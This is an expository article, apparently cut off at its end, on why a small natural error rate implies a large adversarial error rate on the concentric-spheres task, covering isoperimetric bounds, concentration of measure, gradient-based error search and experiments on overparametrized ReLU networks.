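# How a Small Natural Error Rate Becomes a Large Adversarial Error Rate: Concentric Spheres, Overparametrized Networks and the Limits of Robust Learning

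## Natural error, adversarial error and the two-spheres task

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually measure how often it mislabels inputs drawn at random from the data it will be used on. A stricter measure is how often a random input has a point very close to it that the classifier mislabels. These nearby mislabeled points are called adversarial examples. They drew wide attention in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and co-workers published pairs of images that looked the same to a person but received different labels from an accurate neural network.

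Natural and adversarial error rates can differ greatly. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on very simple artificial data, which were points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs, but it still misclassified some inputs close to typical ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described the main phenomenon as a small natural error rate that translates into a large adversarial one. They noted that it appeared with "overparametrized" networks, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data.

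### The two error rates

Let x be an input with n coordinates, h(x) the label that the classifier gives it and c(x) its true label. The error set E contains every input for which the two labels differ. The natural error, also called clean or test error, is the probability μ(E) that a random input from the data distribution falls in this set:

μ(E) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]

One can estimate the natural error rate by drawing fresh inputs and counting the mistakes. If T draws produce none, the rate is below roughly 3/T with 95 percent confidence, so ten million draws without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of three in ten million.

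Adversarial error adds a distance budget, the perturbation radius ε. It is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point x′ within that radius:

adv(ε) = Pr[h(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε] = Pr[d(x, E) ≤ ε]

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, write the same quantity as the probability of an expanded error set, which contains E and every point within ε of it. When ε = 0, the expanded set is E itself and its probability is the natural error. Some papers report the complement instead. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) defines adversarial robustness as the probability that d(x, E) exceeds ε.

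The average distance from a random input to the error set, d(E), condenses the whole curve into one number. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that it equals the area between the curve and 1:

d(E) = ∫ (1 − adv(z)) dz, with z running from 0 to infinity

A small d(E) therefore forces the adversarial error up quickly. At least half of all inputs have a mistake within twice the average distance.

How much the expansion adds to the error depends heavily on the space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the classifier errs on a stretch of length 0.001 in the middle. With ε = 0.01 the adversarial error is 0.021, and ε must be about 0.25 before half of the inputs are within reach of an error. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a point to an error set of fixed probability is at most of order 1/√n, however the errors are arranged.

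### The concentric spheres task

In the task of Gilmer and colleagues, each input lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin of n-dimensional space. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one has radius R, which they set to 1.3. An input is equally likely to come from either sphere, and all points on a sphere are equally likely. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from.

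To sample a point on the inner sphere, one draws a vector z of n independent standard normal numbers and divides it by its length, giving z/‖z‖. Multiplying the result by 1.3 gives a point on the outer sphere. Because the density of z depends only on its length, every direction is equally likely. Most of the paper's experiments use n = 500. The paper calls the radius of 1.3 "a bit arbitrary" and does not study in detail how the results depend on the gap between the spheres.

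They chose the task because they suspected that the geometry of high-dimensional data causes adversarial examples, which is hard to check with images. Nobody can write down the probability density of natural photographs, and an altered photograph does not come with a true label. Without that label, adv(ε) is usually impossible to measure, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. On the spheres, the density is uniform, the length of a vector gives its label, and the experimenter can vary n without changing the rest of the task. One can also design networks that can provably represent a perfect boundary. The set on which the data lie has an exact formula, so they could also test a hypothesis then in circulation, that adversarial examples occur only away from the data.

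In high dimensions, a few coordinates are not enough to tell which sphere a point lies on. At n = 500, the average squared coordinate is 0.002 on the inner sphere and about 0.0034 on the outer one, and this difference is smaller than the random variation in a single squared coordinate. But the sum of all 500 squares determines the sphere exactly.

That sum is also enough to solve the task. A norm-threshold classifier computes ‖x‖ and answers "inner" if it is below 1.15 and "outer" otherwise, which makes no errors on the data. It is also robust to any perturbation of size ε below 0.15, because moving a point by ε changes its norm by at most ε, so a perturbed inner point keeps a norm below 1.15 and a perturbed outer point keeps a norm above it. The threshold is the only number to learn, and one example from each sphere would be enough to set it.

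So a robust classifier exists, and it is trivial to compute. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue from this that the spheres are not evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. In their view, the task is hard only for a given network structure. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a near-perfect robust classifier without being given the norm, using the distances between data points in a modest sample. The puzzle is why ordinary networks trained on up to 50 million examples do not learn an equivalent of the norm rule.

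### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula for adv(ε) compares the classifier's answer at x′ with the true label of x′, but many papers compare that answer with something else. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and co-authored the spheres paper, remarked that the community had no standard definition of the term and that usage had changed over time. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody sorted the usages into three types, called error region, prediction change and corrupted instance.

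The two-spheres task shows where they differ. Points off both spheres have no label in the data, so in the table a point counts as "inner" if its norm is below 1.15. This is the natural convention, and Gilmer and colleagues also use it when they evaluate a network on the whole space. In each case, x starts on the inner sphere and the classifier labels it correctly.

| Definition | x′ counts as adversarial if | Norm rule, x moved outward to norm 1.2 | Network that still answers "inner" after x moves to norm 1.3 | Network that answers "outer" after x moves along the inner sphere |
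|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | no | yes | yes |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | yes | no | yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | yes | no | yes |

In the first case the norm rule's output changes because the true label has changed, but two of the definitions count this as an error. A perfect classifier has zero adversarial error at every radius under the error-region definition, but it can have high adversarial error under the other two.

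Under the corrupted-instance definition, every classifier has an error of at least one half once ε reaches 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. Each point u on the inner sphere has a partner 1.3u on the outer one, and the point 1.15u is 0.15 away from both. Any label a classifier gives 1.15u is wrong for one of the pair. A classifier that labels every point "inner" has an error of exactly one half, so this bound cannot be raised. The norm rule does worse, because when ε exceeds 0.15 an attacker can push every point across its threshold.

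*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter in which the second case in the table occurred. They moved each training point along its radius onto the other sphere. A network trained by gradient descent misclassified all of the moved points. It gave them their original labels, but the correct labels had changed, so every moved point counts as a failure under the error-region definition and none does under the other two.

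A perturbation that stays on the sphere avoids these disputes. It keeps the norm and therefore the true label, whatever the perturbation's size, up to 2, the distance between opposite points of the inner sphere. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions then coincide, and the prediction-change definition agrees with them whenever the classifier labels x correctly. *Adversarial Spheres* therefore takes E to be a subset of the sphere and considers only on-sphere perturbations in its theorem and main measurements.

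Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions nearly agree for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations. In other settings, the definitions can differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that take a string of bits and answer "yes" when every bit in some chosen set is 1. If a learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule checks 5, their formulas give an average of about 50 bit flips to change the learned rule's prediction, but at most 6 to reach a string that it gets wrong.

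Mixing the definitions also leads to misstatements about the spheres. The 2018 result bounds the distance to an error, and the norm rule makes no errors on the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore wrongly describe the result as showing that adversarial examples exist there even for an optimal classifier.

### Searching for errors on the sphere

No one can check every point within ε of an input, so experimenters search. The standard tool is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The gradient of L with respect to the input is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. The search takes a small step that way, returns to the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,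 use the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The sign function keeps only the direction of change in each coordinate, which suits their setting, where the attacker may change every coordinate by up to the same amount.

On the spheres the allowed region is the sphere itself. Gilmer and colleagues maximise the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, subject to ‖x′‖ = ‖x‖. If yₜ is the point that the gradient step reaches, the projection rescales it to the starting norm:

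xₜ₊₁ = ‖x₀‖ · yₜ / ‖yₜ‖

They run the search in two ways. One version continues until the objective stops improving, however far it has travelled, and yields worst-case errors. The other stops at the first misclassified point, to find a nearby error. They estimate d(E) by averaging the distances from 100 random starting points, allowing up to 1,000 steps of size 0.001 from each. They estimate the natural error in the same comparison from 100,000 random samples.

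When such a search finds an error, anyone can confirm it by checking the norm of x′ and the network's answer, though it may not be the nearest error. An error may also exist even if the search finds none. Estimates of d(E) therefore tend to be too high and estimates of adversarial error too low. Gilmer and colleagues saw some sign of this in a few networks that appeared slightly more robust than the geometry permits. They attribute this to noise in both estimates, including searches that missed the closest error.

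How much this matters in practice is partly an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient searches seldom miss the maximum by much. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack directly by planting a known adversarial example in a modified copy of the classifier and checking whether the attack finds one. If the attack fails this test, its failure on the original classifier is little evidence of robustness.

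### Overparametrized networks and the open question

A network is overparametrized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. The largest network in the 2018 experiments had eight hidden layers of width m = 2000 and more than 29 million parameters (p). Its hidden units were ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The finite training sets had between N = 1,000 and N = 100,000 points, so this network had at least about 290 parameters per training example.

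Comparing p with N does not capture everything, though. The smaller ReLU network had two hidden layers of width 1000, or about 1.5 million weights. In one experiment it was trained on 50 million fresh points, so the samples outnumbered the parameters by more than thirty to one. The network was still enormous for a task that a single threshold solves.

A surplus of parameters makes it unlikely that the networks were too small. It also means that many parameter settings fit the same finite training set but differ elsewhere on the sphere, so the setting that training reaches depends on the training method as well as the data.

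Bubeck and colleagues list four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. For the spheres, the norm rule eliminates the first reason at any radius below 0.15. Schmidt and colleagues note that the distribution has only one degree of freedom. They conjecture that the difficulty comes from the chosen model class (the set of functions that a given architecture can represent), which the list does not name separately, rather than from an information-theoretic limit, which would apply to every learner regardless of architecture or computing time.

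That leaves the model class, the training method, the amount of data and the computing time as possible sources of the errors. The distribution limits how far a typical point can be from an error, but the norm rule proves that it does not force a classifier to make errors.

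## Why a tiny error set on a sphere is near almost every point

On a high-dimensional sphere, an error set with a probability of one in a hundred comes close to most points, and even one with a probability of one in a million comes close to many. This is a fact of geometry that does not depend on what produced the errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a revised account of their work on the spheres, state it as their Theorem 5.1. For any model with an accuracy p of at least one half on the inner sphere,

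d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√n)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and O(·) omits a constant factor. The formula does not depend on the architecture, the training method or the position of the errors.

### Most of the sphere lies close to any equator

The first coordinate x₁ of a random point x on the unit sphere is its height above an equator, with the poles at heights 1 and −1. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so x₁² averages 1/n. The full distribution of x₁ follows from the sampling recipe given earlier, which sets x₁ = z₁/‖z‖. For large n, the length ‖z‖ is almost always close to √n, so x₁ is approximately z₁/√n, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n, written N(0, 1/n). Gilmer and colleagues found that this approximation fit points sampled at n = 500.

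At n = 500 the standard deviation of the height is 0.045, and 99 percent of the sphere lies between heights −0.115 and 0.115. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so this holds for any choice of pole.

In high dimensions, a spherical cap (the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut) can have a tiny probability and still reach most of the way from the pole to the region around the equator where nearly all the points are. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, area is spread evenly over all heights from −1 to 1, so a cap that covers 1 percent of the surface starts at height 0.98, right next to the pole. At n = 500, a cap with the same share starts at height 0.104, only about 6 degrees from the equator, and a cap that covers one millionth of the sphere starts about 12 degrees from it.

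### Caps are the hardest error sets to reach

A classifier's errors need not form a cap, so the argument needs a way to handle every other shape. The isoperimetric inequality provides it. In the plane, the disc has the shortest boundary of all regions with a given area, and it therefore gains the least area when one adds a thin strip around it. On the sphere, caps have this property. If C is a cap with the same probability as E, then for every ε

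μ(E_ε) ≥ μ(C_ε)

where the subscript marks a set expanded by ε. Gilmer and colleagues take the result from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman on convex bodies.

The left-hand side is the adversarial error at radius ε. So among all classifiers with the same natural error on the sphere, one whose errors form a cap has the lowest adversarial error at every radius. It also has the largest d(E), because d(E) is the area between the adversarial error curve and 1.

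Splitting the errors up puts more points near an error. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 percent of the sphere at n = 500. If the errors form a single cap, about 85 percent of points lie within 0.15 of an error. If they form two caps of half a percent each at opposite poles, the caps start at heights 0.115 and −0.115. Every point above height −0.035 is within 0.15 of the northern cap, and every point below 0.035 is within 0.15 of the southern cap, so every point on the sphere is within 0.15 of an error.

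### From the cap to a formula

It remains to work out the two quantities for a cap. Let the cap contain the points with x₁ > a/√n. Under the normal approximation its probability is 1 − Φ(a), so matching it to the error set requires

a = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))

For a point below the cap at height x₁, the nearest point of the cap lies due north. Near the equator the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so the distance is about the difference in height, a/√n − x₁. The point is within ε of the cap when x₁ is at least a/√n − ε. Since √n·x₁ is roughly standard normal,

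adv(ε) ≳ 1 − Φ(a − ε√n)

Averaging the distance over all points, and counting points inside the cap as zero, gives

d(E) ≲ [aΦ(a) + φ(a)]/√n

where φ(a) = e^(−a²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density. When the natural error is small, Φ(a) is almost 1 and φ(a) almost 0, so the average distance is about a/√n. This is the form in the theorem, since a = Φ⁻¹(p). At p = 1/2 the theorem's short form would give a distance of zero, although half of the sphere then lies outside E. The term φ(a) corrects this.

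The paper's proof sketch differs in two details. It sets a = Φ⁻¹(μ(E)), which is negative for small errors. The intended value is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)), which the paper uses to plot the bound. The sketch also multiplies the difference in height by √2. The exact factor is 1/cos(θ), where θ is the latitude halfway between the point and the edge of the cap, and it reaches √2 only at 45 degrees. For a typical point and a cap covering one millionth of the sphere at n = 500, θ is about 6 degrees and the factor is 1.006. The √2 is therefore unnecessary near the equator, and it does not change the order 1/√n. The paper's measurements of the distance from a million random points to actual caps closely match the curve without the √2.

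### How large the effect is

The value of adv(ε) depends on how a, which is determined by the natural error, compares with ε√n, which grows with the dimension n. As the natural error shrinks, a grows only like the square root of 2·ln(1/μ(E)). The table gives the smallest adversarial error that the geometry allows on the inner sphere at ε = 0.15, the radius up to which the norm rule is perfectly robust.

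| Natural error on the inner sphere | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 36% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 8% | nearly 100% |
| Natural error needed to keep adversarial error at 1% | 3.5 in 10,000 | 7 in a billion | about 10⁻³⁸ |

These values use the normal approximation and the flat distance. Exact calculations with caps change the percentages for n = 50 and n = 500 by less than half a point.

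At n = 500, lowering the natural error rate by a factor of ten thousand, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only about doubles the largest possible average distance to the nearest error, from 0.104 to 0.213. Doubling it again would require a natural error rate of at most about 10⁻²¹. At n = 5000, an error rate of one in a million allows an average distance of at most 0.067. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

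The last row also shows a limit of testing. A classifier that correctly labels ten million random points from the inner sphere may still have an error rate of three in ten million, and at n = 500 that would make its adversarial error at least 5 percent. Confirming an error rate of 7 in a billion would take more than 400 million draws, and no one could confirm a rate of 10⁻³⁸ by sampling.

The full task involves both spheres, and at least half of the total error probability must fall on one of them. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies the same inequality to that sphere. Each sphere receives half of the inputs, so the error rate there is at least as high as the overall one. If that sphere is the outer one, rescaling it to radius 1 divides distances by 1.3, so a perturbation of 0.15 becomes 0.115 and the three percentages for n =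 500 become 60, 13 and 1.5.

Gilmer and colleagues draw two conclusions from the bound. One is that reducing the natural error is the only way to make a classifier on the spheres substantially more robust. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the theorem only gives an upper limit on d(E). A classifier with scattered errors could become more robust if training gathered them into a cap, even if its natural error stayed the same. The conclusion also depends on the finding that trained networks were already close to the limit.

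They also conclude that adversarial examples are not a special kind of error. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to the correctly classified points instead of the errors shows that, for a natural error of 1 percent at n = 500, at least 97 percent of all errors lie within 0.05 of a correctly classified point. Nearly any error, including one found by random sampling, is therefore a small perturbation of an input that the classifier gets right. They infer that we cannot expect to detect adversarial examples by a feature that distinguishes them from ordinary errors.

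### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires inputs to be spread evenly over the sphere. Suppose 99 percent of them were tightly clustered at one pole and the other 1 percent at the opposite pole. A classifier that misclassified only the smaller cluster would have a natural error of 1 percent, but its errors would be a distance of almost 2 from a typical input.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are clustered in this way, with a large probability on sets of small volume. The norm rule is a robust classifier for the two spheres, so they must meet this condition, and they do because a sphere has no volume in the n-dimensional space around it. Yet within each sphere, the data are spread out enough to make any imperfect classifier fragile. Real image classes may be less spread out, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues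 report.

Among error sets of a given size, caps have the largest average Euclidean distance from points on the sphere. This result changes if a perturbation is measured by its largest change in any coordinate. If a one-in-a-million cap at n = 500 has its pole on a coordinate axis, moving a typical point into the cap requires raising that coordinate by about 0.21. If the pole lies along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, raising every coordinate by about 0.01 is enough. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases, but the largest coordinate change differs by a factor of about 22.

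**Non-zero error.** If E is empty, a is infinite and the lower bound on the adversarial error is zero, so the theorem does not imply that an optimal classifier such as the norm rule has any adversarial error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, whose misreading of the theorem was discussed earlier, correctly explain in the same paper that results based on the error region apply only to classifiers with a non-zero natural error.

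The theorem in the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues contains no claim about learning. A footnote by Mahloujifar and colleagues makes a milder version of the misreading when it says the paper proved the two-spheres problem hard to learn robustly. Gilmer and colleagues report that enough data and a suitable model class can remove the adversarial examples on this task, and they contrast their result with an impossibility theorem that also covers perfect classifiers. Such theorems, including those in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), apply the isoperimetric inequality to the regions a classifier assigns to each class rather than to its errors.

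The theorem also does not explain why a network makes errors in the first place. The authors consider it valuable because it turns the question of why models are vulnerable into the question of why they have any natural error. On the spheres, the second question is harder because a simple rule with no error exists.

### The same argument in other spaces

Much the same argument applies to inputs with Gaussian noise. There, the sets that expand most slowly are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat cut through the whole space. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* uses this to show that if each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ(E)). When σ = 1/√n, a Gaussian vector has length close to 1 and the bound equals a/√n, as on the sphere.

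Mahloujifar and colleagues removed the need to know the extreme sets at all. Their argument uses only concentration of measure, the property of a space that any set of fair size lies close to almost all points. They measure it with the concentration function

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2}

The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of it. In a concentrated space, α(b) is small even for small b. The argument that a small error set is near almost every point then has two steps.

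1. Choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is smaller than μ(E). Then more than half of all points lie within b₁ of an error. To see why, suppose this were false, and let S be the set of points farther than b₁ from every error. S would contain at least half of the space, so all but a share α(b₁) of the points would lie within b₁ of S. The error set is larger than that share, so some error would lie within b₁ of a point of S. But S has no points that close to an error.
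2. The points within b₁ of an error now form a set that covers more than half of the space. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₂) of points lie within a further b₂ of this set, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The proof works for any classifier and any labelling of the space, but it gives no result until the budget is large enough to reach half of the points, so it could not produce the entries of 36 and 8 percent in the table. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates the concentration of the sphere, also starting from a set that covers at least half of it, so the first step is still needed before the restatement can be applied to a rare error. Zhao regards the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

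For many spaces α falls off like a normal tail. A sequence of spaces of growing dimension is a normal Lévy family, after the mathematician Paul Lévy, if there are constants k₁ and k₂ such that

α(b) ≤ k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n)

Inserting this into the two steps shows that all but a share γ of the inputs lie within

[√ln(k₁/μ(E)) + √ln(k₁/γ)] / √(k₂n)

of an error. The theorem as printed places both logarithms under a single root, which gives a smaller distance. The proof supports only the sum of two roots, and an error set shaped like a half-space under a Gaussian distribution is a counterexample to the single root.

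For a fixed natural error, the distance again shrinks like 1/√n. A classifier can keep errors at a fixed distance as n grows only if its natural error falls exponentially in n. Besides the sphere and the Gaussian distribution, the result covers the solid cube and ball, the rotations of n-dimensional space, the permutations of a list, and all product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent.

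The case of bit strings is easy to check by hand. Diochnos and colleagues studied uniformly random strings of n bits, measuring distance by the number of bits flipped (the Hamming distance). The extreme sets are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a given number of flips of some centre. The number of ones in a random string is roughly normal with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball centred on the all-ones string that covers 1 percent of strings therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or about 1.17√n flips from a typical string. Diochnos and colleagues obtain the same figure both as a limit and by direct calculation for n between 1,000 and 100,000. A classifier with a natural error of 1 percent has an adversarial error of 50 percent after about 1.17√n flips and of 99 percent after about 2.34√n. With 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips.

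The distance grows as √n here, while on the sphere it shrinks as 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that this difference comes only from the units. The farthest strings are n flips apart, while the farthest points on the unit sphere are 2 apart, so in both cases the perturbation, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, shrinks toward zero as n grows.

In a product distribution, the coordinates can be of any kind, such as words, pixels or measurements, as long as they are independent. A 1995 inequality by Michel Talagrand shows that, for all but a share γ of inputs, changing √(n·ln(1/(μ(E)γ))) coordinates is enough to produce an error. With 10,000 coordinates and both μ(E) and γ at 1 percent, this gives 303 changes, compared with the 234 that suffice for bits. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from meeting it.

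Concentration on the sphere also applies when inputs have no true label. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) studies how far an input must move to change the sign of a random network's output. For common distributions of the weights, rotating the input has the same effect as redrawing the weights, so a fixed input behaves like a random point on a sphere. If the network's units are odd functions, so that negating the input negates the output, each sign covers half of that sphere. By concentration, a point with the opposite sign then lies, with high probability, within a distance of order 1/√n relative to the length of the input. Daniely's inequality suits large sets like these, but its exponent contains the square of the set's probability, so it is nearly useless for an error set with probability one in a million.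 The two-step argument works better for such small sets because it depends only on the logarithm of the probability.

### From existing errors to findable ones

These results all show that a nearby error exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Random search near the input does not help. On the sphere at n = 500, a step of length 0.15 in a random direction typically changes the height by less than 0.01, while a typical point needs to climb 0.21 to reach a one-in-a-million cap. For bit strings, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, prove that sampling nearby strings fails except with exponentially small probability, as does every method that fixes all its queries in advance or queries only points close to the input.

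Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had shown earlier that a better search can succeed in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Their algorithm works on product distributions. It can draw random samples and check whether any point is an error, but it uses no other information about the classifier. It goes through the coordinates in order, and at each one it estimates the chance of ending up in the error set if it fills in the remaining coordinates at random. It changes the coordinate if this raises the chance by at least a threshold of about 1/√n, or if keeping the current value would lower the chance by that much.

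This method works only when the natural error is well above 1/√n, which is 1 percent for 10,000 coordinates. With a smaller natural error, the starting chance can drop to zero in a step too small to trigger a change. Etesami and colleagues removed this limit by judging each step by the factor that multiplies the chance, so a drop to zero always triggers a change. In an idealised version where the chances are known exactly, the search always ends in an error, after an average of at most √(2n·ln(1/μ(E))) changes. For 10,000 coordinates and a natural error of one in a million, that is about 526 changes. The real algorithm has to estimate the chances by sampling, and it finds errors within a constant factor of the distance at which they exist.

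Its running time is also polynomial in 1/μ(E), because estimating a very small probability takes many samples. The guarantee is therefore useful when the natural error rate is one in a thousand, but has no practical use when it is 10⁻³⁸.

For the unit sphere, the guarantee is weaker. Etesami and colleagues convert the sphere to a Gaussian distribution by giving each point a random length, then apply their search to the coordinates. The search changes about √n coordinates, each by a modest amount, for a total Euclidean distance of about n^(1/4). Scaling back to the unit sphere divides this by √n, so the search finds errors at a distance of about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, while errors exist at about n^(−1/2). At n = 500, the first distance is nearly 5 times the second, before constants and logarithms.

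This bound is not tight. An attacker on the two-spheres task also has more information than the algorithm assumes. The norm of each point gives its true label, and the network's gradient shows which way to move.

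## What trained ReLU networks did on the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with input dimension n = 500 and two hidden layers of 1000 ReLU units. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but they found errors by following the gradient. The paper has several versions, and some of the measurements below appear only in the first or only in a later one.

### No errors in 20 million tests

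Each of the one million training steps used 50 new points, so the network saw 50 million points, each once. Training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Both hidden layers used batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit during training so that its values over the current batch have mean 0 and variance 1.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the network on ten million points drawn from each sphere, and it labelled all of them correctly. They describe its error rate as below one in ten million, a slightly stronger claim than the test supports. A network with exactly that error rate would label all 20 million points correctly about one time in seven. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is 1.5 in ten million over both spheres, or three in ten million on the inner sphere alone.

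The on-sphere search still found errors close to typical points, at a mean distance of 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The network trained on about 25 million points from the inner sphere, but the nearest of them to a new random point would typically be more than 1.2 away, so a typical input was much closer to an error than to any training example.

These errors have the same probability density as the points the network gets right, so on this task adversarial examples also occur within the data distribution. The network also makes errors off the spheres, and these are closer. In the first version of the paper, Gilmer and colleagues searched between the spheres for the nearest point that the network labelled "outer". On average it was 0.0796 from the starting point and had a norm of 1.07. A move with these average values goes 0.07 outward and about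 0.04 sideways. With the norm rule the distance would be 0.15, about twice as far.

In a two-dimensional slice through the input space along random directions, the decision boundary was close to a circle of radius 1.15, although the network had never trained on points between the spheres. When one of the directions pointed to a worst-case error, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently labelled some points with a norm above 2 as "inner". In a slice through two worst-case errors, it misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Such a circle takes up no area on a sphere in 500 dimensions, so random tests would almost never land near it.

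Random tests were just as uninformative away from the data. Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 points at each of a range of norms and counted "inner" as correct below 1.15 and "outer" as correct above it. Accuracy rose quickly on either side of 1.15, until the samples contained no errors. But the gradient search found errors as far away as norms 0.6 and 2.4.

### Errors disappear in low dimensions

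In two dimensions, the same architecture trained on only 100 points made no visible errors on either circle when the researchers plotted its predictions on a dense set of points. The first version of the paper gives about n = 60 as the highest dimension at which they could train a ReLU network and find no errors by search. The later version reports finding none below n = 100. A search can miss errors, so neither figure proves that networks in lower dimensions have none.

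In the later version, the mean distance to an error settled at about 0.7 for n = 100 and at 0.17 to 0.18 for n = 500. The geometry explains only part of this fourfold drop. If the search came close to the nearest errors, a mean distance of 0.7 at n = 100 means the natural error was at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, since a larger error set would have to be closer. With the same natural error at n = 500, the mean distance could be as large as about 0.33. The network at n = 500 therefore either was less accurate or had its errors arranged less favourably, and the test of 20 million points could not show which.

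### Sixty models close to the cap bound

The cap bound gives the largest average distance to an error that is possible for a given natural error. To see how close trained networks come to it, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models at n = 500. They used three architectures:

- the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1000 units;
- a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 2000 units and more than 29 million parameters;
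- a quadratic network with 1000 hidden units, whose boundary is an ellipsoid.

The researchers trained each architecture on a fixed set of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply of new ones, with four random seeds for each combination. They measured the natural error and the average distance on the inner sphere several times during training, so one model could provide several points on the curve.

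All three architectures stayed close to the bound while their errors were frequent enough to measure. The theorem doesn't require this. With a natural error of one in a thousand, a single cap gives an average distance of 0.138, while two equal caps at opposite poles give about 0.11. The largest network, with 29 million parameters, could have scattered its errors much more widely, but it did about as well as the quadratic one.

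Measurement noise is large enough to explain why a few models appeared to beat the bound. If a model makes ten errors on 100,000 random points, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. Over that range, the largest possible distance falls from 0.174 to 0.159.

One cannot measure an error rate much below one in 100,000 with the same 100,000 points, and models trained on 10,000 or more points eventually became too accurate to plot. The comparison therefore covers only networks that were early in training or trained on little data, which excludes the network that passed 20 million tests.

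### The most accurate network was worse than geometry requires

If that network's error rate on the inner sphere is at the limit of three in ten million, the bound allows an average distance to the nearest error of up to about 0.22, but the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. A search can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so the true gap between the network and the bound is at least this large.

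This small difference corresponds to a large difference in natural error. If the network's errors had formed a single cap at an average distance of 0.18, they would have covered about three in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, and the test would have found nearly 300 errors.

The errors must therefore have been more spread out than a single cap. One arrangement that fits the numbers has six equal caps, at both ends of three perpendicular axes, with a total probability of three in ten million. This gives an average distance of 0.18. The adversarial error at radius 0.15 would be about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single cap of the same total size. If the natural error was below the limit, the errors must have been even more spread out.

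When their errors were frequent enough to measure, the 60 models could not have become much more robust without a lower natural error rate. The most accurate network had some room to improve, but most of its fragility still comes from the geometry, because even the best arrangement of an error set of the same size would have increased the average distance to the nearest error by only about 0.04.

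### Errors that depend on the training sample

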